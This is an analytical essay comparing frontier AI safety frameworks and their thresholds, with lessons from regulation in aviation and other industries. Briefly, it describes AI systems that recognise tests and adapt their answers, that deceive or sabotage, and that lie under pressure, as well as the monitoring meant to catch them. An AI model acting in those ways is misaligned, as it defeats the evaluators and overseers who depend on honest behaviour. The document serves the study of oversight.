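# Outcome-based safety thresholds for frontier AI, and how to verify them

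## Ways of writing a safety threshold

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023, and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Most frameworks contain thresholds, limits that the developer sets in advance. If a model crosses one, the developer has committed to a stated response, such as stronger security or a halt to release. An outcome-based threshold specifies either a harm that the model could help cause or a measured result. Developers also promise in their frameworks to install particular safeguards or follow particular steps, and checking those promises takes a different kind of evidence.

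The frameworks grew out of the idea of an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. People can accept such a promise whether they expect dangerous capabilities within months or never, because it requires little more than testing until a model has the capability. It also helps to set the condition early, because safeguards against weapons and cyber risks can take a long time to build and decisions become ad hoc without limits set beforehand, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. Some commitments about what the developer will do once the condition is met have since become weaker. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study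 of changes to the frameworks, quotes an Anthropic promise to pause training until a named security standard was in place, and later wording under which the company would delay only while it believed it had a significant lead.

Sixteen companies agreed to a set of safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived in AGORA, 2024) commits each company to publish a framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies may define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. In the extreme case, a company that cannot keep risk below its thresholds commits not to develop or deploy the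 model at all.

Governments made a similar promise at Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still found that outsiders could hardly compare companies' thresholds, because the thresholds differed so much and depended so heavily on private tests. Meanwhile, some of the practice has become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers.

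There is no agreed figure for "catastrophic". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, where the word means more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage, and the US emergency agency FEMA, whose definition has no number. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set much lower thresholds: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. An attack that killed 200 people and did little economic damage would therefore be catastrophic under both state laws but not under the UK register. The Forum describes the risks that belong in a framework by four features: the model adds to what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it even if it is unlikely, and it could be sudden or irreversible.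 The usual candidates are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI behaviour.

### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has a quantity to watch, a cut-off, a rule for what evidence counts, and a response. The Carnegie Endowment's worked example, about a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, has all four. The quantity is the chance that a malicious actor with the model's advice succeeds in producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, and the cut-off is a "substantial" chance. The response is to release the model only where a determined actor would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that cannot do this should neither deploy nor store the model.

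The evidence rule is the hard part because nobody can run the ideal experiment. It would set novices to work on a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Researchers can use laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen instead, but as of 2024 developers mostly used quicker tests, such as biology questions that are easier than the real task. If the model does badly on these, the developer can argue that it is below the threshold. This rule-out test works in only one direction, because a good score does not show that the model could guide someone through the whole job.

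A workable rule must also specify how hard testers should try to get the model's best performance (elicitation), how much margin to leave for error and, most importantly, what to do when the evidence is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. If those companies had required proof of danger before acting, the same test results would not have led them to add safeguards.

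### Types of threshold

The usual way of classifying thresholds comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members write their own frameworks. Its February 2025 brief groups thresholds by the quantity they track.

A compute threshold limits the computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Forum regards such thresholds as simple to understand and measure, but as an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms can make small models dangerous, and some very large models are harmless, so the Forum recommends using compute only as a first filter. Experts outside the industry broadly agree. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that compute alone should not decide whether a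 risk is unacceptable scored 1.20.

A capability threshold uses something the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen, as a proxy for risk. According to the Forum, capability is closer to the hazard than compute is and easier to measure than risk, which explains why this type of threshold is the most common. But it may not reflect how people will use the system after release. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold as a capability together with adequate safeguards, while acknowledging that others mean the capability alone. The second meaning is more useful here because it keeps the limit separate from the response. In the survey, a "red line" is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

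The Forum's example of outcome-based thresholds is the framework Meta published in February 2025. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable and, for each, describes threat scenarios in which a model could help bring the outcome about. It then assesses whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's argument that a capability on its own can overstate the danger. The Forum adds that scenarios stay useful longer than lists of capabilities and work well for skills with both good and bad uses. It mentions no drawback, but on a strict reading of "uniquely enable", no model can meet the test after a rival has released an equally helpful one.

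A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. It is the most explicit form of outcome-based threshold, although the Forum lists it separately. The Forum considers it the threshold most directly linked to effects on society, but very hard to apply today because there is little historical data, the failures may be of new kinds, and someone has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

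This typology leaves out two other kinds of promise. In a design-based commitment, a developer promises to build in specified safeguards. In a process commitment, it promises to carry out specified steps, such as testing or reporting, whatever the results. Both are comparatively easy to check, but neither limits the harm directly. They are also more common than thresholds. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks included deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, while nine included capability thresholds.

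The table below writes one hazard, help with a biological weapon, in each of the six forms. The wordings and numbers are illustrations only.

| Form | How the rule might read | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training took more than 10^26 operations | Computing work done during training |
| Capability threshold | The model can give expert-level guidance on producing a known pathogen | The model's performance on expert-written tasks |
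| Outcome-based threshold | People with basic training could carry out a described attack with the model, and could not without it | Success rates with and without the model, on harmless stand-ins for the real steps |
| Risk threshold | The model adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people | Number of would-be attackers, their chance of success with and without the model, and the likely death toll |
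| Design-based commitment | Every public version has a filter that blocks requests about dangerous pathogens | Presence of a working filter in each version |
| Process commitment | Outside biosecurity experts test each model before release and report to the board | Records of the tests and reports |

These rules can give different results for the same model. A model might answer expert questions very well while novices who use it still fail at the laboratory bench because they lack practical skill. That model crosses the capability threshold but not the outcome-based one. Anterola and colleagues find a real case of this in cybersecurity, where a model could meet OpenAI's "High" level, which describes what the model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires additional expected harm at severe scale. A developer can also keep a design-based commitment while the hazard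 remains, if its filter works as designed but users find phrasings that get past it.

### Two meanings of "outcome"

People use "outcome" to mean either harm in the world or a measured result. Suppose that in a trial 40 percent of novices with a model complete a laboratory task, compared with 10 percent of those without it. The difference is called uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with a stated alternative, the baseline. Uplift is an outcome only in the second sense. To estimate expected deaths from it, one also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how well the task represents the steps at which most of them fail, and how many people a successful attack would kill.

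The distinction between a forecast of harm and a measured score matters because a threshold has to work before catastrophic harm occurs. A developer can measure a score today, but the score is only as informative as the argument connecting it to the harm, and that connection can weaken once developers start working towards the score. Schuett and colleagues' respondents agreed (1.20) that thresholds are open to this problem, known as Goodhart's law. When a company reports that its model stayed below an outcome-based threshold, it is worth checking whether the company means a forecast or a score. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report adds to the confusion by using "outcome-focused threshold" for something else, a limit that applies after safeguards.

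### Before and after safeguards

Risk managers in older industries distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks set limits on both, in sequence. The developer first uses a capability threshold to check whether the model could enable extreme harm if released without safeguards. If the model crosses that threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, companies make the final decision at this second step, and undertake to proceed only if they assess that residual risks would stay below their thresholds.

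The two stages need different tests. Before safeguards are added, testers try to find the most the model can do, so they try to remove its refusals and give it good tools. Afterwards, they attack the safeguards. The result of this second test also depends on how the developer releases the model, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo its training to refuse. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of the release method with a multiplier on harm. They set it at 1 for a model the public can reach through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model anyone can download.

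Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers choose very different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. A moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If a rule allows each new model to add up to two percentage points to the chance of some harm, compared with what is already available, five successive models that each add one point will all pass, but together they will raise the chance by five points. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, avoids this problem. The Forum objects that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

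### Distance from the harm

The closer a threshold is to the harm, the more relevant it is and the harder it is to measure. Training compute is easy to measure but reveals little about danger. The added probability of a deadly attack matters most, and it can't be measured directly. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two, with a drawback. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when the threshold that triggers them isn't directly tied to a concrete harm.

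Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts in autumn 2024. Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts most strongly supported the one that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They also agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22), but were neutral (0.00) on using a risk threshold as a strict rule for or against release, mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, so their survey is better evidence about how to write thresholds than about whether to have them.

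One approach is to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capability would produce that much risk, and then test for the capability. Experts in the survey mildly supported this overall. Those outside the private sector leaned in favour (0.70), while those inside it were neutral (−0.08). Anterola and colleagues attempted something similar in three areas. They obtained figures for cyberattacks, but these rest largely on their own assumptions about attack volumes and success rates. They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too weak to support any numerical limit. For AI systems that automate AI research, they proposed a usable limit based on the pace of AI progress rather than on harm.

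## What the published frameworks say

Meta and Anthropic both rewrote their frameworks in 2026, dropping some fixed responses and relying more on case-by-case judgments of whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 on 7 April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. The table gives two thresholds from each company, with the wording shortened.

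| Developer and level | Threshold | Type | Numerical cut-off | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, high | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario for a catastrophic outcome | Outcome-based | None | Deploy only with validated safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Meta, critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Outcome-based | None | Tighten access to the weights; develop and deploy only with validated safeguards |
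| Anthropic, known weapons | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | Capability | None | Own plan: keep current protections or better. Advice to all developers: make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely |
| Anthropic, automated research | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress accelerates dramatically because of automation | Capability, or a measured effect | Cost within a factor of five of the staff's; twice the normal rate of progress | Own plan: security research, logging of critical development work, published reports. Advice to all: strong arguments covering users, insiders and the models themselves |
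| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating known threats | Capability, worded as uplift | None | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks, without human help | Capability | None | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

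Only the threshold for automated research includes a number. The others depend on words such as "substantially", "significantly" and "meaningfully", so it matters who interprets them. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes recommendations to senior management. OpenAI sets pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but the group weighs the results together with all the other evidence.

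### Meta's outcomes-led method

Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and works back to the model capabilities that could contribute to them. One of its biological outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills. Meta's staff, with outside experts where appropriate, describe threat scenarios that could lead to this, such as a small cell learning enough science to carry out complex laboratory work. They then list the enabling capabilities a model would need for the scenario to work. In this case, those capabilities include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level skill in the relevant speciality, and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts.

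The last step is to assess the model. Testers typically use a version without safeguards and try to get its best performance, so that the result is an upper limit on the risk. They start with rule-out tests, and if the model does well on these, Meta moves on to slower, more realistic work, such as uplift studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. Where possible, it compares the model's scores with a level it believes would remove an obstacle for attackers, such as the performance of a human specialist.

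Meta states its thresholds as outcomes but applies them largely through capability tests, and for cybersecurity it gives example pass marks. To decide whether a test result means that a model has reached a threshold, Meta has to judge whether the model's capabilities would be a material factor in a scenario that leads to catastrophe. It concedes that the route to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and involves much besides the model. Outsiders can't examine this judgement closely because Meta isn't publishing the detailed steps of each scenario while it works out how to balance openness and security.

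Meta bases its framework on outcomes because it expects the catastrophes it wants to prevent to change less than the capabilities of any particular model, so the framework should need less rewriting. This is plausible for the outcomes themselves, though Meta may add or remove both outcomes and scenarios. It also has no fixed set of tests and expects to replace them as models improve, so two models assessed a year apart could face the same outcome-based threshold but quite different tests.

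Meta's framework includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. The outcome must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path. It must be catastrophic, with large, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale, cost or level of skill using existing tools without general-purpose AI. Its effects must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

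These criteria make the framework practical, as Meta intends, but they exclude any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate, however serious. Meta lists several such dangers as "emerging", including swarms of AI-controlled drones and a gradual loss of human oversight as organisations come to depend on AI. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on the same list, partly because the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material, which a model can't supply. Meta uses other internal processes for harms that unfold slowly. OpenAI chooses its risk areas by very similar criteria and acknowledges that Meta's 2025 framework informed them, so the two frameworks probably miss some of the same dangers.

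Meta added loss of control as a risk area in 2026. The "outcomes" it defines for this area are failures in the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or monitor it in use, rather than harms in the ordinary sense. Meta reasons that many routes to catastrophe involve one of these failures, while the eventual harm may be impossible to foresee. It assumes that a system that had stopped performing as intended would cause catastrophic harm sooner or later. This approach gives testers something to look for today, such as a model that can recognise a test and adapt its answers. But the threshold depends on that assumption being right, and in practice it works much like a capability threshold.

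### What Meta changed

The main standard in the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In version 2 it is whether the model could "substantially contribute to" one. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor in an outcome, and a substantially contributing one as a material factor. A model meets the new standard more easily, and the change closes most of the loophole that exempted a model that merely matched a rival's. Meta still uses the old phrase in one half of its definition of the critical level, for deployments whose risk it cannot mitigate.

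The responses became less strict at the same time. According to Meta's change log, the measure for the critical level changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for the high level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Suppose testers find that a model gives a small group substantial but not indispensable help with a known pathogen. The model now reaches at least the high level, which it might not have done under the old standard, and Meta may deploy it once validated safeguards have reduced the risk. If the help were indispensable, the 2025 version would have called for Meta to stop development, but version 2 lets it continue if its safeguards are good enough. Meta will therefore probably need safeguards for more models and have to stop work on fewer.

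This makes the evidence about safeguards much more important, but Meta's wording on safeguards is inconsistent. The main threshold table allows development of a critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable. The explanation below the table is stricter and requires safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The entry for high-risk models doesn't include this qualification.

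Version 2 also covers more models. In 2025, a model counted as "frontier" only if it exceeded the most advanced models in existence, so a model that only equalled a rival's best was excluded. Version 2 includes any highly capable model that is reasonably likely to surpass Meta's existing models in one of the risk areas, or to match a model that Meta has already found able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It also includes any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train.

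### Anthropic's move from safety levels to arguments

Anthropic built its first policy, of September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own list of required controls. It then removed the fixed parts in stages. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also dropped two numerical rules, on the share of computing power to spend on elicitation and on a sixfold buffer, because, it said, specific methods can quickly become outdated. Anthropic described its new safeguard requirements as "more outcome-focused", meaning that it would set the standard of protection and leave the choice of controls open.

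Since version 3, of February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only to describe the protections in place for existing models. For future models, it describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. Once a model can help people who have basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions that users can't reliably bypass and precautions against opportunistic theft.

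More dangerous capabilities require stronger safety arguments. If a model can stand in for the few specialists able to develop novel weapons, the argument has to hold even against well-funded teams. If AI systems have extensive access and some capacity for deception, the developer should argue that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. At first, this argument may rest mainly on the systems' limited capabilities. Later, it would probably need monitoring, restrictions on access, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

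Anthropic combines a capability threshold with an outcome-based response. Once a model has the capability, the developer must show that harm hasn't become much more likely, and can use any means to do so. Anthropic says it chose this approach because it can't yet specify in advance which tests will determine that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It calls a list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Experience supports at least part of this reasoning, since by 2024 the company's most accurate tests were changing so often that it had found prior board approval impractical.

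Outcome-based thresholds make developers harder to compare. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment and mitigation. An outsider can check whether a company has installed a particular filter, but would need an agreed standard to judge whether its argument is "strong". Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which arguments are adequate. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors could do some of this voluntarily in the meantime.

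The outcome-based part of Anthropic's policy is also the least binding. The strong arguments are part of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own plans, listed in a separate column, are mostly design-based and process commitments. For known weapons, it will maintain protections at least as robust as its current ones, which include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), access controls and rewards for people who report flaws. It also expects to meet the recommended standard for these weapons, but does not guarantee it.

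### When Anthropic would delay a model

The 2024 version still contained what Anthropic called a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready, whatever competitors did. Version 3 has no such unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
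- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help amateurs build a known biological weapon, but could not do the work of Anthropic's researchers, would trigger neither commitment. Anthropic would still have to maintain the protections in its own plan. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it may pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

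Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable for a single company that can't influence the others, but every company can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The new commitments also require knowledge of competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

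### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents US health authorities consider most dangerous. It is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the production of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. For self-improvement, the Critical level is fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise from either a superhuman research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up in producing new generations of models.

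OpenAI describes the harm it is worried about for each threshold. For the High threshold in biology, this is a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks with known agents. The harm explains where the threshold is set, but OpenAI doesn't have to estimate that harm to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. It considers the likelihood of harm at the next stage, when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

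That phrase has drawn criticism. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, called the new version clearly better than the old one but objected that its passages on safeguards generally specified no level of assurance, and so didn't commit OpenAI to much. OpenAI does commit to choosing a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a level it must reach. It doesn't publish those levels in the framework, so the objection still holds for readers who have only that document.

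Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has also allowed it to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is narrower than Anthropic's approach because OpenAI still starts from a requirement that applies whatever others do.

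### The unfinished rewrite

The Critical level was the least developed part of OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards it would need at that level, so if a model reached it, further development would halt until OpenAI had done so. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company promised to "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold and released the model two days later. It appears not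 to have published a new framework by early December.

*Path to Astra* (2026), an OpenAI blog post, sets out the safeguards for a Critical cybersecurity model that were missing from the 2025 framework. This may satisfy the framework's wording, since OpenAI never specified where the missing standards had to appear. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI halted development in the meantime. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. The framework doesn't define "halt further development" clearly enough to settle whether this was sufficient. Even with a clear definition, an outsider would need records of the training to apply it.

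In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a text written for legal requirements as a companion to the Preparedness Framework. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is a notable addition because OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Anthropic also uses separate documents where the law requires more than its policy covers. A comparison of only the best-known frameworks can therefore miss commitments that a company has made elsewhere.

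### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closer than the others to wording its thresholds as risks. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the critical level for weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold for cyberattacks uses the same phrase. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, so these thresholds refer directly to the quantity that matters most. But DeepMind gave no figure for either probability or severity, so its staff must decide how much additional harm is enough.

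xAI went the other way in its risk management framework of August 2025 and set numerical limits on benchmark results. To deploy a model, it required an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and a rate of dishonest answers below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These are outcomes only in the sense of measured results. They are easy to compare with a test report, but they reveal little about how likely an attack is. Meta has since added similar figures as examples, including a score of at least 40 percent on MASK for models that reach certain levels of capability.

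### Severity and baselines

Two companies can use almost the same words and still set different limits, because they measure from different fixed baselines. OpenAI compares what novices can do with a model's help to what they could do with the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

Meta is less consistent about its baseline. It judges whether an outcome is "net new" against a world without general-purpose AI, but its definition of an uplift study gives the control group textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". The second baseline rises as existing models improve, so the measured uplift could shrink while the models become more dangerous. A reader of Meta's test results would need to know which baseline the testers used.

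The companies also differ on how bad a catastrophe has to be. For OpenAI, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic refers to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deliberately avoids a statutory definition. Meta sets no figure. An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under California's law but not as severe harm for OpenAI, although OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

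### Grading the texts

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any company had a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a capability threshold at which it would pause development.

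The scores are low partly because a young industry is being compared with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accident data and established regulators. The specific gaps are more informative than the total scores, and the 2026 revisions have not closed them. Meta's second version names the people responsible for decisions and lists what the company will publish, which should improve its governance score. But it still has no numerical limit on risk, and both Meta and Anthropic have moved further from a fixed point at which they would stop.

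All such grades apply to documents. The documents show what a company promised on a given date, and successive versions show how the promise changed. This is useful because a company can't easily deny its own published words. But the documents can't establish whether anyone ran the tests properly or acted on the results. A company may test its models thoroughly despite having a vague framework, or ignore a detailed one under commercial pressure. Anthropic plans to commission a review of its compliance with its policy about once a year, but the reviewers will look at the main procedural commitments, not substantive outcomes.

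## Outcome rules and design rules in other industries

Regulators chose between fixing a result and fixing a method long before AI companies wrote safety frameworks, and scholars have studied how some of those choices turned out. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that they apply to. A design rule ("technology-based" in their terms) applies to what the firm does, and specifies the equipment it must use or the steps it must follow. An outcome rule ("performance-based") applies to what the work produces, such as pollution or injuries, and leaves the method open. A management rule ("management-based") applies to planning, and requires the firm to identify its hazards and decide how to control them. Frontier safety frameworks contain rules similar to all three, but AI developers have mostly written the rules for themselves.

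### When each kind of rule works

The best argument for outcome rules is that firms know more about their products than any regulator can. A carmaker that has to meet an emissions limit can adjust the fuel mixture, make the car lighter or fit a pollution control device, as Coglianese explains in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). If the regulator chose one device for everybody, it would cost some firms more than necessary and work badly for others, and firms would have no reason to look for a better one. Outcome rules should also last longer, because an emissions limit still makes sense after engineers invent something new.

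US presidents of both parties have told agencies to favour outcome rules or flexible approaches. But *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) finds that the reasons for preferring outcome rules remain largely theoretical, because researchers have done little empirical work on how well the rules perform. Coglianese and his co-authors have also written much of the criticism of outcome rules, often based on well-known failures. Those cases are good evidence of how outcome rules go wrong, but not of how often they do.

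Design rules are easier to inspect than outcome rules, and they also work when the outcome is rare or comes too late to be useful. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, gives an example. Manufacturers usually have to show that dangerous system failures are sufficiently unlikely, but the FAA exempts some evacuation equipment, including emergency lighting. Too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out its probability, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

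For an outcome rule to work, someone must be able to measure the result accurately and at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer combine this condition with a second one, about how similar the firms are and how stable their technology is:

| | Firms are similar and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is cheap to measure | Outcome rule or design rule | Outcome rule |
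| The outcome is difficult or expensive to measure | Design rule | Management rule |

A regulator doesn't always need to measure an outcome directly. Coglianese and Lazer mention carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can calculate from a plant's inputs without installing detectors. This works because chemistry fixes the relationship between inputs and emissions. No comparable relationship connects a model's score on a biology test to the number of attacks people will carry out with its help.

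For catastrophic harms, frontier AI therefore belongs in the bottom right of the table. The technology changes too quickly for design rules, even though the leading developers are fairly similar at any given moment. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its lists of required controls.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

US rules for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. "Catastrophic" means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

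The figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that roughly 10 percent of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such faults together. Checking every possible fault against a shared limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aeroplane had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

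10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The second and third numbers are rough guesses, but the calculation starts from the accident rate of an existing industry. The FAA has kept the result because aeroplanes certified this way have proved acceptably safe in service. AI developers have no comparable rate to start from, which is why Anterola and colleagues had to rely heavily on assumptions for their cyberattack limits.

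Most AI frameworks set no numerical limits, which is fairly normal, since people in other fields have also found it hard to settle on a number. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites a survey of officials who help write US building codes, in which only 20 percent were comfortable specifying an acceptable loss of life.

No manufacturer can confirm a one-in-a-billion rate by watching for failures, since a single aeroplane would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aeroplane has two control channels and needs only one, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail on 1 flight in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one in every hundred failures has a cause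 that disables both channels, such as a fire, both will fail on about 1 flight in 10 million, a hundred times over the limit.

Because the calculation is sensitive to this assumption, the FAA backs up the number with design rules. A single failure must not be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, and multiple failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Manufacturers normally combine several protections, such as backup systems, physical separation and warnings to the crew. The FAA states that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates the failure can happen.

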